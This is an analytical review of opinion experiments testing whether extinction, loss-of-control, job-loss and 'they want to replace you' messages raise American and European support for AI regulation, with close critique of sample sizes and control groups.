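# Does telling people that AI developers want to replace them build support for regulation? The message-testing evidence

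## What the replacement message says and what it means to move an audience

Campaigners who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to choose what to warn people about. Some use an extinction message, which warns that AI could kill everyone, whether or not anyone intends it. Others use a loss-of-control message (people could become unable to direct or stop AI systems) or a corporate-power message (AI enriches or empowers a few companies or billionaires at the public's expense), and many talk about jobs. A replacement message adds a motive, the claim that identifiable people intend AI to take the place of humans. Researchers can test whether this motive wins more support for regulation than a plainer warning through message testing, a branch of opinion research in which they show different wordings to different people and compare their responses.

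The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, provides some clear examples of the replacement message. A heading in its *New Poll* (2026) reads "Voters reject the 'race to replace' approach to AI". The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, was more direct in a press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, where he accused AI corporations of "racing toward smarter-than-human AI that is designed to replace people". The release promotes a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Prince Harry, who signed the call, used gentler wording that blames nobody: "The future of AI should serve humanity, not replace it."

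The other signatories in the release give different warnings. The actor Stephen Fry fears a power that people could neither understand nor control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, points out that developers see a significant chance of human extinction. Another actor, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, complains of companies that want to "make zillions of dollars serving ads". Someone who favoured a ban after reading the whole release might have been responding to any of these warnings or to the list of names, and there would be no way to tell which.

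### Successionism, and three things "replace" can mean

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to succeed humanity as the dominant form of intelligence. Some technologists hold it openly. Richard Sutton, a University of Alberta computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (training an AI system by trial, error and reward), set out his version in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view about how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. From this he concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", and he thinks people should be proud of it. The abstract of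 his talk *The future of AI* similarly describes AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", which people should meet with courage and a sense of adventure.

Sutton's words meet the definition of successionism but fit the replacement message badly. He predicts and welcomes succession. He doesn't say he means to bring it about in a way that harms anyone, and his successors might be augmented humans. He told Patel that it is our choice whether to count AIs as part of humanity, and that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". A campaigner who quotes him to show that AI's builders want to get rid of you has to leave all of that out. The podcaster Daniel Faggella comes closer to stating an intention in *Richard Sutton*, an episode of his "Worthy Successor" series, when he asks how people should define and *create* a successor to humanity. Faggella's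 notes also list Sutton as a research scientist at Keen Technologies, a laboratory that aims to build artificial general intelligence, so at least one successionist does build AI. Two people's views can't show how many of the people running the largest companies agree with Sutton.

The word "replace" is also ambiguous, because campaigners use it in three senses. AI can replace people as workers, which is the sense most pollsters ask about. It can replace them as companions; the Future of Life Institute also asked voters whether AI should replace family, friends, faith and community. Or it can replace them as a species, which is Sutton's subject. Aguirre's "replace people" could mean any of these.

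The vagueness of "replace" may help campaigners, since each listener can supply whichever sense frightens them most, but it makes results harder for researchers to interpret. If support for a law rises after people read "they want to replace you", fear of unemployment may account for the whole increase, and we would learn nothing about successionism. There is some reason to suspect this. American voters leaned towards economic disruption when pollsters asked whether that or AI falling out of human control worried them more, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*. This is only a hint about how people hear the word, because losing control of AI isn't the same as giving way to a successor species. But it's a good reason to ask of every result which kind of replacement the audience had in mind.

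### Taking the message apart

A full replacement message has four parts: a harm, a victim, a culprit and an intention. In the invented example "The people who run the AI companies want machines to replace you", the harm is replacement, the victim is "you", the culprits are the people who run the companies, and the word "want" expresses the intention. Removing any one of these parts produces a different message.

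| Missing part | What remains | Kind of message |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | "The people who run the AI companies are building machines that could replace you." | A charge of recklessness |
| Intention and culprit, with "replace" meaning workers | "AI could take your job." | Job loss |
| Intention and culprit, with "replace" meaning the species | "AI could kill you and everyone else." | Extinction |
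| Replacement as the harm | "The people who run the AI companies want more money and power, and you will pay for it." | Corporate power |
| Victim | "The people who run the AI companies want machines to do the work." | Hardly a warning; it could come from a company's own investor presentation |

The first row matters more than it might seem to. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* recounts how Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with an extinction warning that drew over 110 million views. His post accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Coxon's charge has a harm, a victim and a culprit, but no intent to cause the harm, because a gambler hopes to win.

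So an extinction message can already carry plenty of blame, and a fair comparison has to account for that. Suppose a researcher finds that "they want to replace you" does better than "AI could take your job". The second message has neither a culprit nor an intention, so the first may do better because it gives people someone to be angry with. To measure what the intention adds, the researcher has to keep the culprit in both versions and change only the purpose. When "replace" means replacing the human species, the right comparison is a message like Coxon's accusation, in which a named group takes a terrible risk but does not want it to go wrong.

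### What counts as moving someone

"Moving an audience" can mean changing any of several things, and a message may change one without the others. The easiest to measure is perceived risk, which is how likely or how serious people think a harm is. Support for a policy, such as mandatory safety testing or a ban on superintelligence, comes next. Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others, as distinct from their opinion on it. Researchers can also measure vote choice, usually by asking people to pick between hypothetical candidates, and action, for instance by offering a real petition and recording who signs.

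A person can become more frightened of AI without becoming keener on regulation, because they don't trust the regulator. Many Americans are in roughly that position. In a May poll by CBS News (2026) and the polling firm YouGov, 67% said US government policy probably or certainly will not make sure that people use AI in appropriate ways. Changing votes is harder still, because even a voter whom the message fully persuades may have nobody to vote for if they trust neither party on AI. In September, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, as Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* for the polling centre AP-NORC.

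Whatever the outcome, showing that a message *caused* a change takes a comparison with people who did not see it. Researchers get one through random assignment. A computer decides by lot who reads the message and who reads nothing, or reads something unrelated. Because only chance separates the two groups, they should be alike on average in everything else: party, age, prior fear of AI, how they felt that morning. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the message did it. That difference is the persuasion effect:

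persuasion effect = average outcome among people who saw the message − average outcome among people who did not

The effect of one ingredient takes a further group. The incremental effect is what a message achieves beyond a comparable message that lacks the ingredient, in this case the claim that someone intends replacement:

incremental effect = average outcome with the full message − average outcome with the same message minus the intention

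In an invented example, 70% of people who read nothing support a law. Support is 75% among those who read that AI companies are building machines that could take their jobs, and 76% among those who also read that the companies want this to happen. The full message has a persuasion effect of six points, but the claim about what the companies want accounts for only one. Without the middle group, researchers would have attributed all six points to that claim.

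Detecting differences that small requires large samples. With 1,000 people in each group and support near 70%, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to four points between two groups that read the same message. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points, a study needs about 8,000 people per group, and more than 30,000 for a difference of one point. A small study that finds no difference between two warnings may therefore have missed a real one.

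Agreement is different from persuasion and much easier to produce. The Future of Life Institute showed voters paired statements, and eight in ten preferred a future in which AI serves people and does not replace them to one of fast, lightly regulated progress. This result shows which statement voters preferred, but not whether reading it changed anyone's mind. The institute's account describes no comparison group that didn't see the statement, and most of the voters may already have held that opinion. A slogan can get 90% agreement and have a persuasion effect of zero. This may be especially likely for the slogans that get the most agreement, because people easily agree with what they already think.

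### Where American opinion stood in 2026

By autumn 2026, most Americans already agreed with the campaigners on many points. In the AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults that Labow reported, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and a similar share wanted the same for protecting workers. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a Quinnipiac computer scientist, noted that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. That could favour messages that blame people, although those who misuse AI systems are usually not those who built them.

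When 86% of people already support independent standards, a message can raise support by at most 14 points, and the remaining people are presumably the hardest to convince. Because of this ceiling effect, both a brilliant message and a mediocre one could appear ineffective on that question.

The replacement message is also limited because most people already believe its accusation, at least where "replace" means workers. CBS News asked what AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use for, and 78% said yes to replacing human workers. Just as many said yes to giving the companies themselves more power. There's more room to persuade Republicans, 71% of whom already believed the companies want to replace workers, compared with 83% of Democrats. Many people also believe the companies have better motives, with 71% saying they want scientific and medical advances. A message might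 still change how much weight people give to the desire to replace workers. The pollsters didn't ask whether developers want AI to succeed humanity as a species, so that claim may well be new to most people, though they might not believe it.

How much a message can raise support depends a lot on the question. Fewer people think AI is developing too quickly (64%, in the survey that Labow reported) than back independent safety standards (86%), so a message has more room to raise agreement on the first question. There is even more room with demanding policies, since Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Researchers are more likely to see opinions change if they ask about a ban on superintelligence, or let people say how strongly they support a rule, than if they ask whether safety standards are a good idea.

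A message has the most obvious room to raise the salience of AI, meaning how much the issue matters to people when they vote. In another AP-NORC survey, from October, only 35% of adults counted AI among the things that mattered most to their vote, against 85% for the economy and 84% for living costs, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports a similar Gallup result among registered voters, who put the economy, healthcare and the Iran war first. So a large majority want AI regulated, but for most of them it isn't a top issue when they vote.

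AI's low ranking leaves room for a message to raise it, but a message may not do so. People may rank AI low because they have more pressing concerns, such as rent, which no wording will change. Still, Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* describes polling in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance but had risen more than any other over the past year. Job news, data centres and power bills could explain that rise without any campaigning, and only an experiment that measures salience could show whether a message adds to it.

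## Experiments comparing extinction warnings with present-day harms

Some critics would object to extinction warnings even if they worked. They argue that people can only worry about so much, so headlines about the end of humanity reduce concern about biased algorithms, deepfakes and lost jobs, and that this suits the technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested what they call the "distraction hypothesis" on 10,800 people. They also tested whether reading about an AI catastrophe makes people any more afraid of one, which campaigners need to know first.

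### Five headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi, of the University of Zurich's political science department, ran three experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned participants to read no headlines or five headlines, each with a short lead text, about existential risk (extinction or a comparable catastrophe), immediate risks, or AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

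Participants then rated both kinds of harm on up to three measures: *capability* (how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm), *likelihood* (whether it would happen within ten years), and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did). The table shows how much the existential headlines changed these ratings. The p-value, adjusted for the number of tests, is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

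| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
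| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise of 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 7% of the scale's range. The June result also depends on the scale used, since the effect on the ten-point version is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for multiple tests. That adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and 69 tests at the usual threshold would produce three or four false positives by chance alone.

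The capability question also covers both what AI will do and what it could do. After the first experiment, the researchers worried that it mixed up how likely a harm is with how large its impact would be. Someone might agree that AI could wipe out humanity and still be confident that it won't. The article reports no test of whether the headlines made people think a catastrophe was more likely within ten years, which is closer to what a campaigner would want to know.

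The experiments offer little evidence that extinction warnings distract people from present-day harms, as critics claim. In February, the existential headlines made AI seem more capable of immediate harm. Only the May result favoured the critics: readers of these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed statistical significance after adjustment, and it didn't recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every harm instead of one per category. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that talking about long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to the problems AI causes now.

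The hedge "automatically" is sensible because Hoes and Gilardi measured individuals who had just read five headlines. Many of those who complain about distraction are thinking of how years of coverage affect legislators, funders and newspaper editors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as humanlike, similarly counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention as open.

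Participants also rated immediate harms well above existential ones, both for AI's capability of causing them and for their likelihood. These ratings don't show that campaigners should talk about immediate harms instead. People may rate misinformation as a likely harm because they have already heard a lot about it, in which case another headline would change their views little. Comparing the messages requires knowing how far the immediate-risk headlines moved people, and the article's tests cover only the existential ones. The same difficulty with familiarity applies to the message ranking in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which put existential risk last among its themes.

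Five headlines are also limited exposure to the argument. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a Harvard talk and discussion about AI existential risk. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. But the audience chose to attend and already put the risk at 50%, so it was not much like the general public. There was also no comparison group, so the 20-point rise can't be treated as a persuasion effect.

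### From fear to support for regulation

Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about AI governance and a petition for responsible AI development, but their article reports no effects on either. Evidence on regulation comes from an American experiment published in a science communication journal in 2025. In May 2024, the researchers surveyed 3,165 people from an online panel matched to the census on age, sex, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a 405-word mock news article about AI's risks, another read a 426-word article called "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", and a control group read no article.

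The articles took opposite views of the same topics. The hopeful one predicted personalised learning, for example, while the other suggested that students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers. It also warned of surveillance and harm from unfeeling robots. These are mostly everyday harms, some of which already occur, and they are far less severe than extinction.

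On seven-point scales, people who read the risk article rated AI's future effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life 0.80 points lower than the control group did. Their support for developing AI fell by 0.67 points, but their rating of how important it is for the federal government to regulate AI rose by only 0.21. The gap between the last two results is the study's most useful finding for campaigners, since it suggests that reducing support for AI is much easier than increasing support for regulation. A ceiling effect may partly explain the gap. The benefits article wasn't much use to opponents of regulation either, since it raised support for AI development by 0.24 points but didn't detectably reduce support for regulation.

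The risk article also reduced people's faith that science solves more problems than it creates. That faith fell by 0.22 points, about as much as support for regulation rose. Campaigners who want the public to trust scientists' warnings about AI might not think the added support justifies that loss.

These effects may be somewhat overestimated. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so its impatient members stayed in the sample. The groups may therefore have differed in more than what they read. The article also combined so many harms that the experiment can't show which one caused the effects. Testing whether a warning about jobs alone would work as well requires an experiment on jobs, such as the one Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*.

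An earlier American experiment tested a message closer to an extinction warning, a single sentence saying that AI would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read it and 58% among people who read no message. The 405-word article had a much larger effect, but the two messages differ in both length and subject, and either could explain the gap.

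### Fear, hope and credibility

The most direct evidence on extinction and regulation comes from an experiment in Johanna's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, which she describes in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI is advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misuse them or if they get out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article also described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article began with fear and moved on to hope.

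The fear article raised perceived risk the most. Among people who read it, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share giving the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. The mixed article came second and the hope article last.

She then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. The hope article had the highest average, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, so a summary posted beneath her write-up goes too far in claiming that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation". Assuming a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which is typical for such a scale, her study had enough people (about 300 per group) to reliably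 detect only differences of 0.4 points or more. That is nearly twice the effect of the 405-word risk article compared with no article. She therefore had little chance of detecting a difference between two reasonably persuasive articles on this question, and the hope article's lead may be due to chance.

People who felt more fear supported regulation more, so if fear were all that mattered, the fear article should have raised support much more than the hope article. Johanna suggests that it did less well than that because readers found it less credible and were less convinced that regulation would work. She does not attribute the pattern to hopeful feelings making people want regulation. On her account, a frightening article's overall effect depends on whether the fear it causes raises support more than the doubt it causes lowers it.

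Credibility also limited the rise in perceived risk, but the effect of fear was strong enough to outweigh it. When she asked about a six-month pause in some AI development, the fear article had the strongest effect, and hopeful feelings *reduced* support. This makes some sense, because a reader who has just learned that capable people are working on the problem has less reason to want AI development stopped, and perhaps more reason to fund a regulator. If the pattern holds up, the right tone depends on the policy, and fear would be more useful to campaigners for a ban on superintelligence than to campaigners for safety standards.

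This finding may not hold up. The study randomly assigned which article people read, but not how credible they found it or how afraid they felt. People who already wanted AI regulated may have been readier to believe any article that pointed in that direction, in which case credibility would go along with support for regulation without causing it. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, also pointed out that with only one article per emotion, some other feature of the text could explain the difference. Johanna herself says that she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical analysis.

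Some independent evidence on credibility points the same way. In *The hype effect*, an experiment on exaggerated news about AI science, people who felt more anxious rated every type of source as less credible. This is also a correlation, and distrust of a story's source could instead make the story more unsettling. A proper test would hold fear constant and vary credibility, for instance by giving everyone the same frightening article but attributing it to a respected scientist for only half of them.

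### Getting people to act

Johanna also asked whether people intended to read more about AI risks or bring them up in conversation over the next six months. Readers of the fear article and the hope article both had slightly stronger intentions than the control group. But people don't always act on their intentions. In *When Fear Backfires*, an experiment on threatening messages in general, frightened participants said they wanted to share more posts, but they wrote fewer words about them and handed in their summaries sooner.

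*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, describes a British trial by Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies protest movements. In March 2026, the organisation had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index of how well each harm mobilised people, environmental damage scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

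This preregistered randomised trial produced the most discouraging result so far for campaigners who lead with extinction, but the index makes it hard to know how discouraging. Scores of 14 and 100 may reflect only a modest difference, because an index can stretch a small gap across its whole range. The practical measure is how many more people signed after reading about one harm than after reading about another. The lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned eight groups, with job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk among the topics. If the lab kept to that number, each group had about 430 people, and chance alone could easily have produced a gap of six percentage points in signatures between two equally effective messages.

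The essay argues that events outside the laboratory fit the same pattern. About 300 people came to a London protest organised by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition takes far less time than going to a protest. The people in Pennsylvania also had a particular building to oppose and a local authority that could reject it. They may have succeeded more because their demand was achievable than because of the kind of harm involved, which would fit Johanna's finding that people support regulation more when they think it will work.

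Another online experiment gives some support to the results at the top of the index. It found that negative messages about AI's environmental impact raised support for regulating AI. But people who sign a petition because of data centres' water use may not want the same rules as people who fear extinction.

### Loss of control as a separate message

All of these extinction messages also talk a good deal about loss of control. In Hoes and Gilardi's existential risk narrative, AI systems "elude human control" and catastrophe may follow, and Johanna's articles describe both systems that escape control and people who misuse them. So when such a message works, we can't tell whether readers responded to the prospect of dying or of losing control. The difference matters to campaigners because someone who finds extinction far-fetched might still accept that people could lose the ability to switch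 a system off, and most Americans already want the government to treat human control of AI as a high priority.

Researchers have rarely tested a message about loss of control alone. The closest they have come is a pilot by Wilson, an advocate of building a mass movement for AI safety, who gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts. One was a story about people gradually losing control of AI. Another reported experts' concerns, a third compared superintelligence to a more familiar situation, and a fourth explained why an AI system might take its goals too literally and seek resources to achieve them. He then asked participants how the text had affected their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation, and converted their answers to points.

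The loss-of-control story scored highest on both questions, averaging 1.88 for concern and 2.04 for regulation. The text about literal goals scored lowest, at 1.24 and 1.60. But with about 25 readers per text, these gaps are weak evidence that some texts work better than others. If all four texts were equally effective, chance would produce differences at least this large about 18% of the time for concern and 40% of the time for regulation.

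Wilson draws a firmer conclusion from the overall figures, since 79% of participants said they had become more concerned and about as many said they had become more supportive of regulation. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because he had no control group and asked people whether they had changed their minds straight after they read something obviously meant to change them. Many people will say yes to be polite, and a fifth of his participants were his friends and relatives.

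Other researchers measure loss of control as a belief. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asks participants before and after the experiment whether, for instance, advanced AI systems may become harder for humans to override. The instructions tell them to judge only how the AI system behaves, not what the people who build or run it intend. This is a sensible precaution in a study of how people think about machines, but it excludes developers' intentions, which are the subject of the replacement message.

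### A threat that nobody wants

These experiments offer some encouragement to campaigners who want to say that AI developers mean to replace humanity. After reading about a threat to the whole species, people rated AI as somewhat more dangerous, and in Johanna's study they supported regulation more than people who read nothing. The British trial suggests that getting people to act is harder.

But all these messages describe a catastrophe that happens to people, and nobody in them wants humanity to give way to machines. The closest any of them comes to a villain is the bad actor in Johanna's articles, who misuses AI but didn't build it. The experiments therefore test the harm and the victim in a replacement message but not the intention, so they can't show what the intention would add.

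If credibility matters as much as Johanna thinks, telling people that AI developers want to replace them could help or hurt. A sceptical reader can check a quotation from a named technologist who welcomes succession, but can't check most predictions of extinction. But "they want this to happen" is a bigger claim than "this might happen", and some readers will dismiss it as a conspiracy theory. Her finding about whether regulation works could also matter, because it may be easier to imagine a law restraining a few people with a plan than one restraining a technology, unless those people seem too rich and powerful for any law to stop.

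Johanna's fear article would be a good starting point for testing this. Half the participants could read it unchanged, and the other half could read it with an added paragraph quoting someone who hopes AI will succeed humanity. The main obstacle is sample size. If the added paragraph had half the effect of the entire 405-word risk article, or about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale, researchers would need roughly 4,000 people in each group to detect it reliably, whereas Johanna had about 300.

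## Experiments on job loss and on blaming companies or elites

Experiments on job loss test the replacement message as it applies to workers. They also come closer than extinction warnings to blaming someone, because when a machine takes over a person's work, someone else usually keeps the wages that person would have earned. Battiston and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments to find out why a technology that most people expect to destroy jobs has hardly become a party-political issue.

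### Three speeches about automation

The researchers surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. A control group of 3,304 read nothing. Everyone else read one of three short speeches by an invented politician and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicts fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, says the benefits will increasingly go to "tech tycoons", and promises to protect workers. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicts higher productivity, new jobs and more creative work, and promises not to let "misplaced fears" hold technology back. In the balanced speech, the politician calls the future uncertain, mentions both sets of possibilities (including the claim about tycoons), and promises both to promote AI and to protect workers.

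The tycoons are the only people in the pessimistic speech a reader could blame. They profit from automation, but the politician never says that the tycoons want to get rid of workers, and occupations simply "become outdated". The speech therefore has a harm and a victim, but it only partly blames the tycoons and doesn't suggest that anyone intended the harm. It also promises help, which most warnings about AI don't.

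Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and gave two arguments for their answer. Later they could choose one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three speeches, or decline to sign any. The table shows each speech's effect in percentage points, compared with the control group.

| Speech | Who might be blamed | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses in their arguments | Willing to sign any petition |
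|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Tycoons who collect the benefits | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Balanced | Tycoons who may collect most of them | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | Nobody | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

In the control group, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene, so a 6.7-point rise is a respectable effect for a speech of about 130 words. The rise was 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, where it could be due to chance. The researchers asked about AI's expected effect on jobs only before the speeches, not after them, so the arguments are the best evidence of what the speeches led people to think.

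"Intervene" is vague, though, and the results for specific policies are much odder. Participants could choose any number of policies from a list of nine. The researchers combined two of these (stronger regulation of AI and social media, and breaking up the big technology companies) as constraints on big tech. Among people who passed an attention check, the pessimistic speech raised support for these constraints by 2.5 points. The optimistic speech, which doesn't mention tycoons and praises the technology, raised it by 2.4. The balanced speech raised it the most, by 4.8. If resentment of tycoons were driving support for regulating their companies, the optimistic speech should have raised support less than the pessimistic one.

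The comprehension questions may explain part of this. Some participants gave up when they reached them, especially younger, poorer and less educated people. As in the experiment with the 405-word risk article, impatient people stayed in the control group, and patient people may tick more boxes on a list of policies. When the researchers kept only readers who had made few mistakes, the optimistic speech appeared to raise support for constraints on big tech by 4.4 points and for redistribution by 5.0. Battiston and colleagues suggest that the larger effects among careful readers mean their main results are underestimates. But it is hard to see why a speech praising automation would increase support for redistribution, so a difference in who remained in each group seems at least as likely an explanation. The researchers reweighted the sample for age, sex, income, education and employment, and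 their results held up, but they couldn't reweight it for patience.

A safer comparison is between the two groups that answered questions about a speech. Support for intervention was about nine points higher among people who read the pessimistic speech than among those who read the optimistic one. The content of the speech clearly affected support, though it is less certain how far each speech moved people from their starting point.

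### Willingness to sign, and signatures

Only the optimistic and balanced speeches reduced people's willingness to sign a petition, though the paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", doesn't make that distinction. The pessimistic speech, which warned about jobs, won some people over on policy but had no detectable effect on signing in general, or on signing the petition to protect workers, which 17% of the control group chose. Given the margin of error, its true effect on signing any petition could be anything from a fall of nearly two percentage points to a rise of about three.

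These results also concern what people said they would do. About 43% of participants said they would sign, but only 320 of them, about 3%, signed on Change.org. The researchers could not link those signatures to the speeches, so nobody knows which speech produced the most. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

In Social Change Lab's British trial, more than a quarter signed. The ease of signing probably explains more of the gap than what people read. Battiston and colleagues had to put the link at the end of the survey because the polling company would not allow it earlier. Campaigners might gain more signatures by removing a click from the signing process than by refining their message.

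The speeches mostly changed the minds of people who had disagreed with them. The pessimistic speech raised concern about job losses chiefly among people who began optimistic about AI and work, and the optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists. The researchers see this as one reason politicians avoid the subject, since it doesn't give a party an issue that divides voters. The same result is encouraging for a campaign that wants a broad majority for regulation.

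There is no sign that reading one speech had a lasting effect. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, support for intervention no longer differed between the groups. But with roughly 750 people per group, they could easily have missed an effect half the original size, and Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government had given people other things to think about.

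### Whether blame adds anything to a warning about jobs

Measuring the effect of mentioning tycoons would require a version of the pessimistic speech without them. Jeffrey (2021), in *Automation and the future of work*, made something close to that comparison in a preregistered experiment on 2,500 people in the United Kingdom. As people felt more vulnerable to automation, their support for redistribution stayed the same or fell. It rose when they also read rhetoric about the rich benefiting from automation at workers' expense.

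This is the best evidence for adding a culprit to the message, because the threat had an effect only when the accusation was added. But redistribution fits a complaint about the rich unusually well. Someone who thinks the rich are taking more than their share has a more obvious reason to want higher benefits than to want safety tests for AI models. The rhetoric was also about who gains from automation, and did not accuse anyone of wanting to replace workers.

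Other research suggests why the threat of job loss alone might not build support for regulation. In an American experiment, Ladreit, then a doctoral student at Bocconi University, found that people did not consider automation particularly unfair to workers and thought firms were justified in automating. If people see job loss as an ordinary result of progress, they may feel sorry for the workers without thinking that anyone has done wrong. Blaming companies could then build support by making job loss seem unjust, and saying that companies *intend* to replace workers might do this more forcefully than saying that they profit from it. But blame might also fail, because people who think firms are entitled to automate may not object to hearing that they intend to.

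Populist rhetoric does not reliably help the politicians who use it. In *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation*, Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) showed people in ten countries excerpts from candidates' speeches promising to protect workers from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changing consumer demand. Some candidates added populist rhetoric, some added both populist and ethno-nationalist rhetoric, and some added neither. People supported protecting workers from technology less than protecting them from the other two threats. Workers who felt vulnerable to technology liked every type of candidate, including those who made the promise without attacking anybody.

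In a British experiment with about 9,000 people, populist arguments on average made voters think less of hypothetical candidates and did not change their views on the issues, though they did change the views of voters already inclined to support the candidate. So an attack on tech billionaires may persuade people who like the person making it and annoy everyone else, which would be a problem for campaigners who need votes from both parties.

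The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to talk about social problems, tested blame in a different context in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The report draws on research with 8,255 people. Of these, 7,867 took part in three online experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, and the others in a pilot survey, interviews and focus groups. In the experiments, people read one of several short messages or no message before answering questions. Nearly all the messages concerned biased AI systems and the harm they do to Black, Brown and low-income communities, and none was mainly about jobs.

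Two of the messages say that AI echoes what is wrong with society, but one blames society's biases in general, while the other says that powerful people have most of the control and that AI echoes their interests. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 1.75% higher with the message about bias than with no message, and 6.5% higher with the message about power. Mentioning the powerful may explain the difference, but so could chance, because the experiment split 3,379 people among 14 messages and a control group, or about 225 each. The message about power also says that the harm is unintentional, which makes it almost the opposite of a claim that someone wants to replace you.

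FrameWorks Institute also tested blunter messages about corporate power, including one saying that big corporations rig the system and build AI that raises their profits while ignoring the harm. The researchers measured support for policies such as letting citizens sue companies over harmful AI products, but they don't report how this message or any other affected that support. Organisations that give advice on messaging tend to publish what worked, so the omission weakly suggests that the effects were small. The institute still recommends naming the powerful, mainly because of what people said in interviews before and after reading such messages. Many went on to talk about solutions such as industry regulation. However, the interviews had no comparison group, and people who have just read that corporations need to be held accountable are likely to bring it up.

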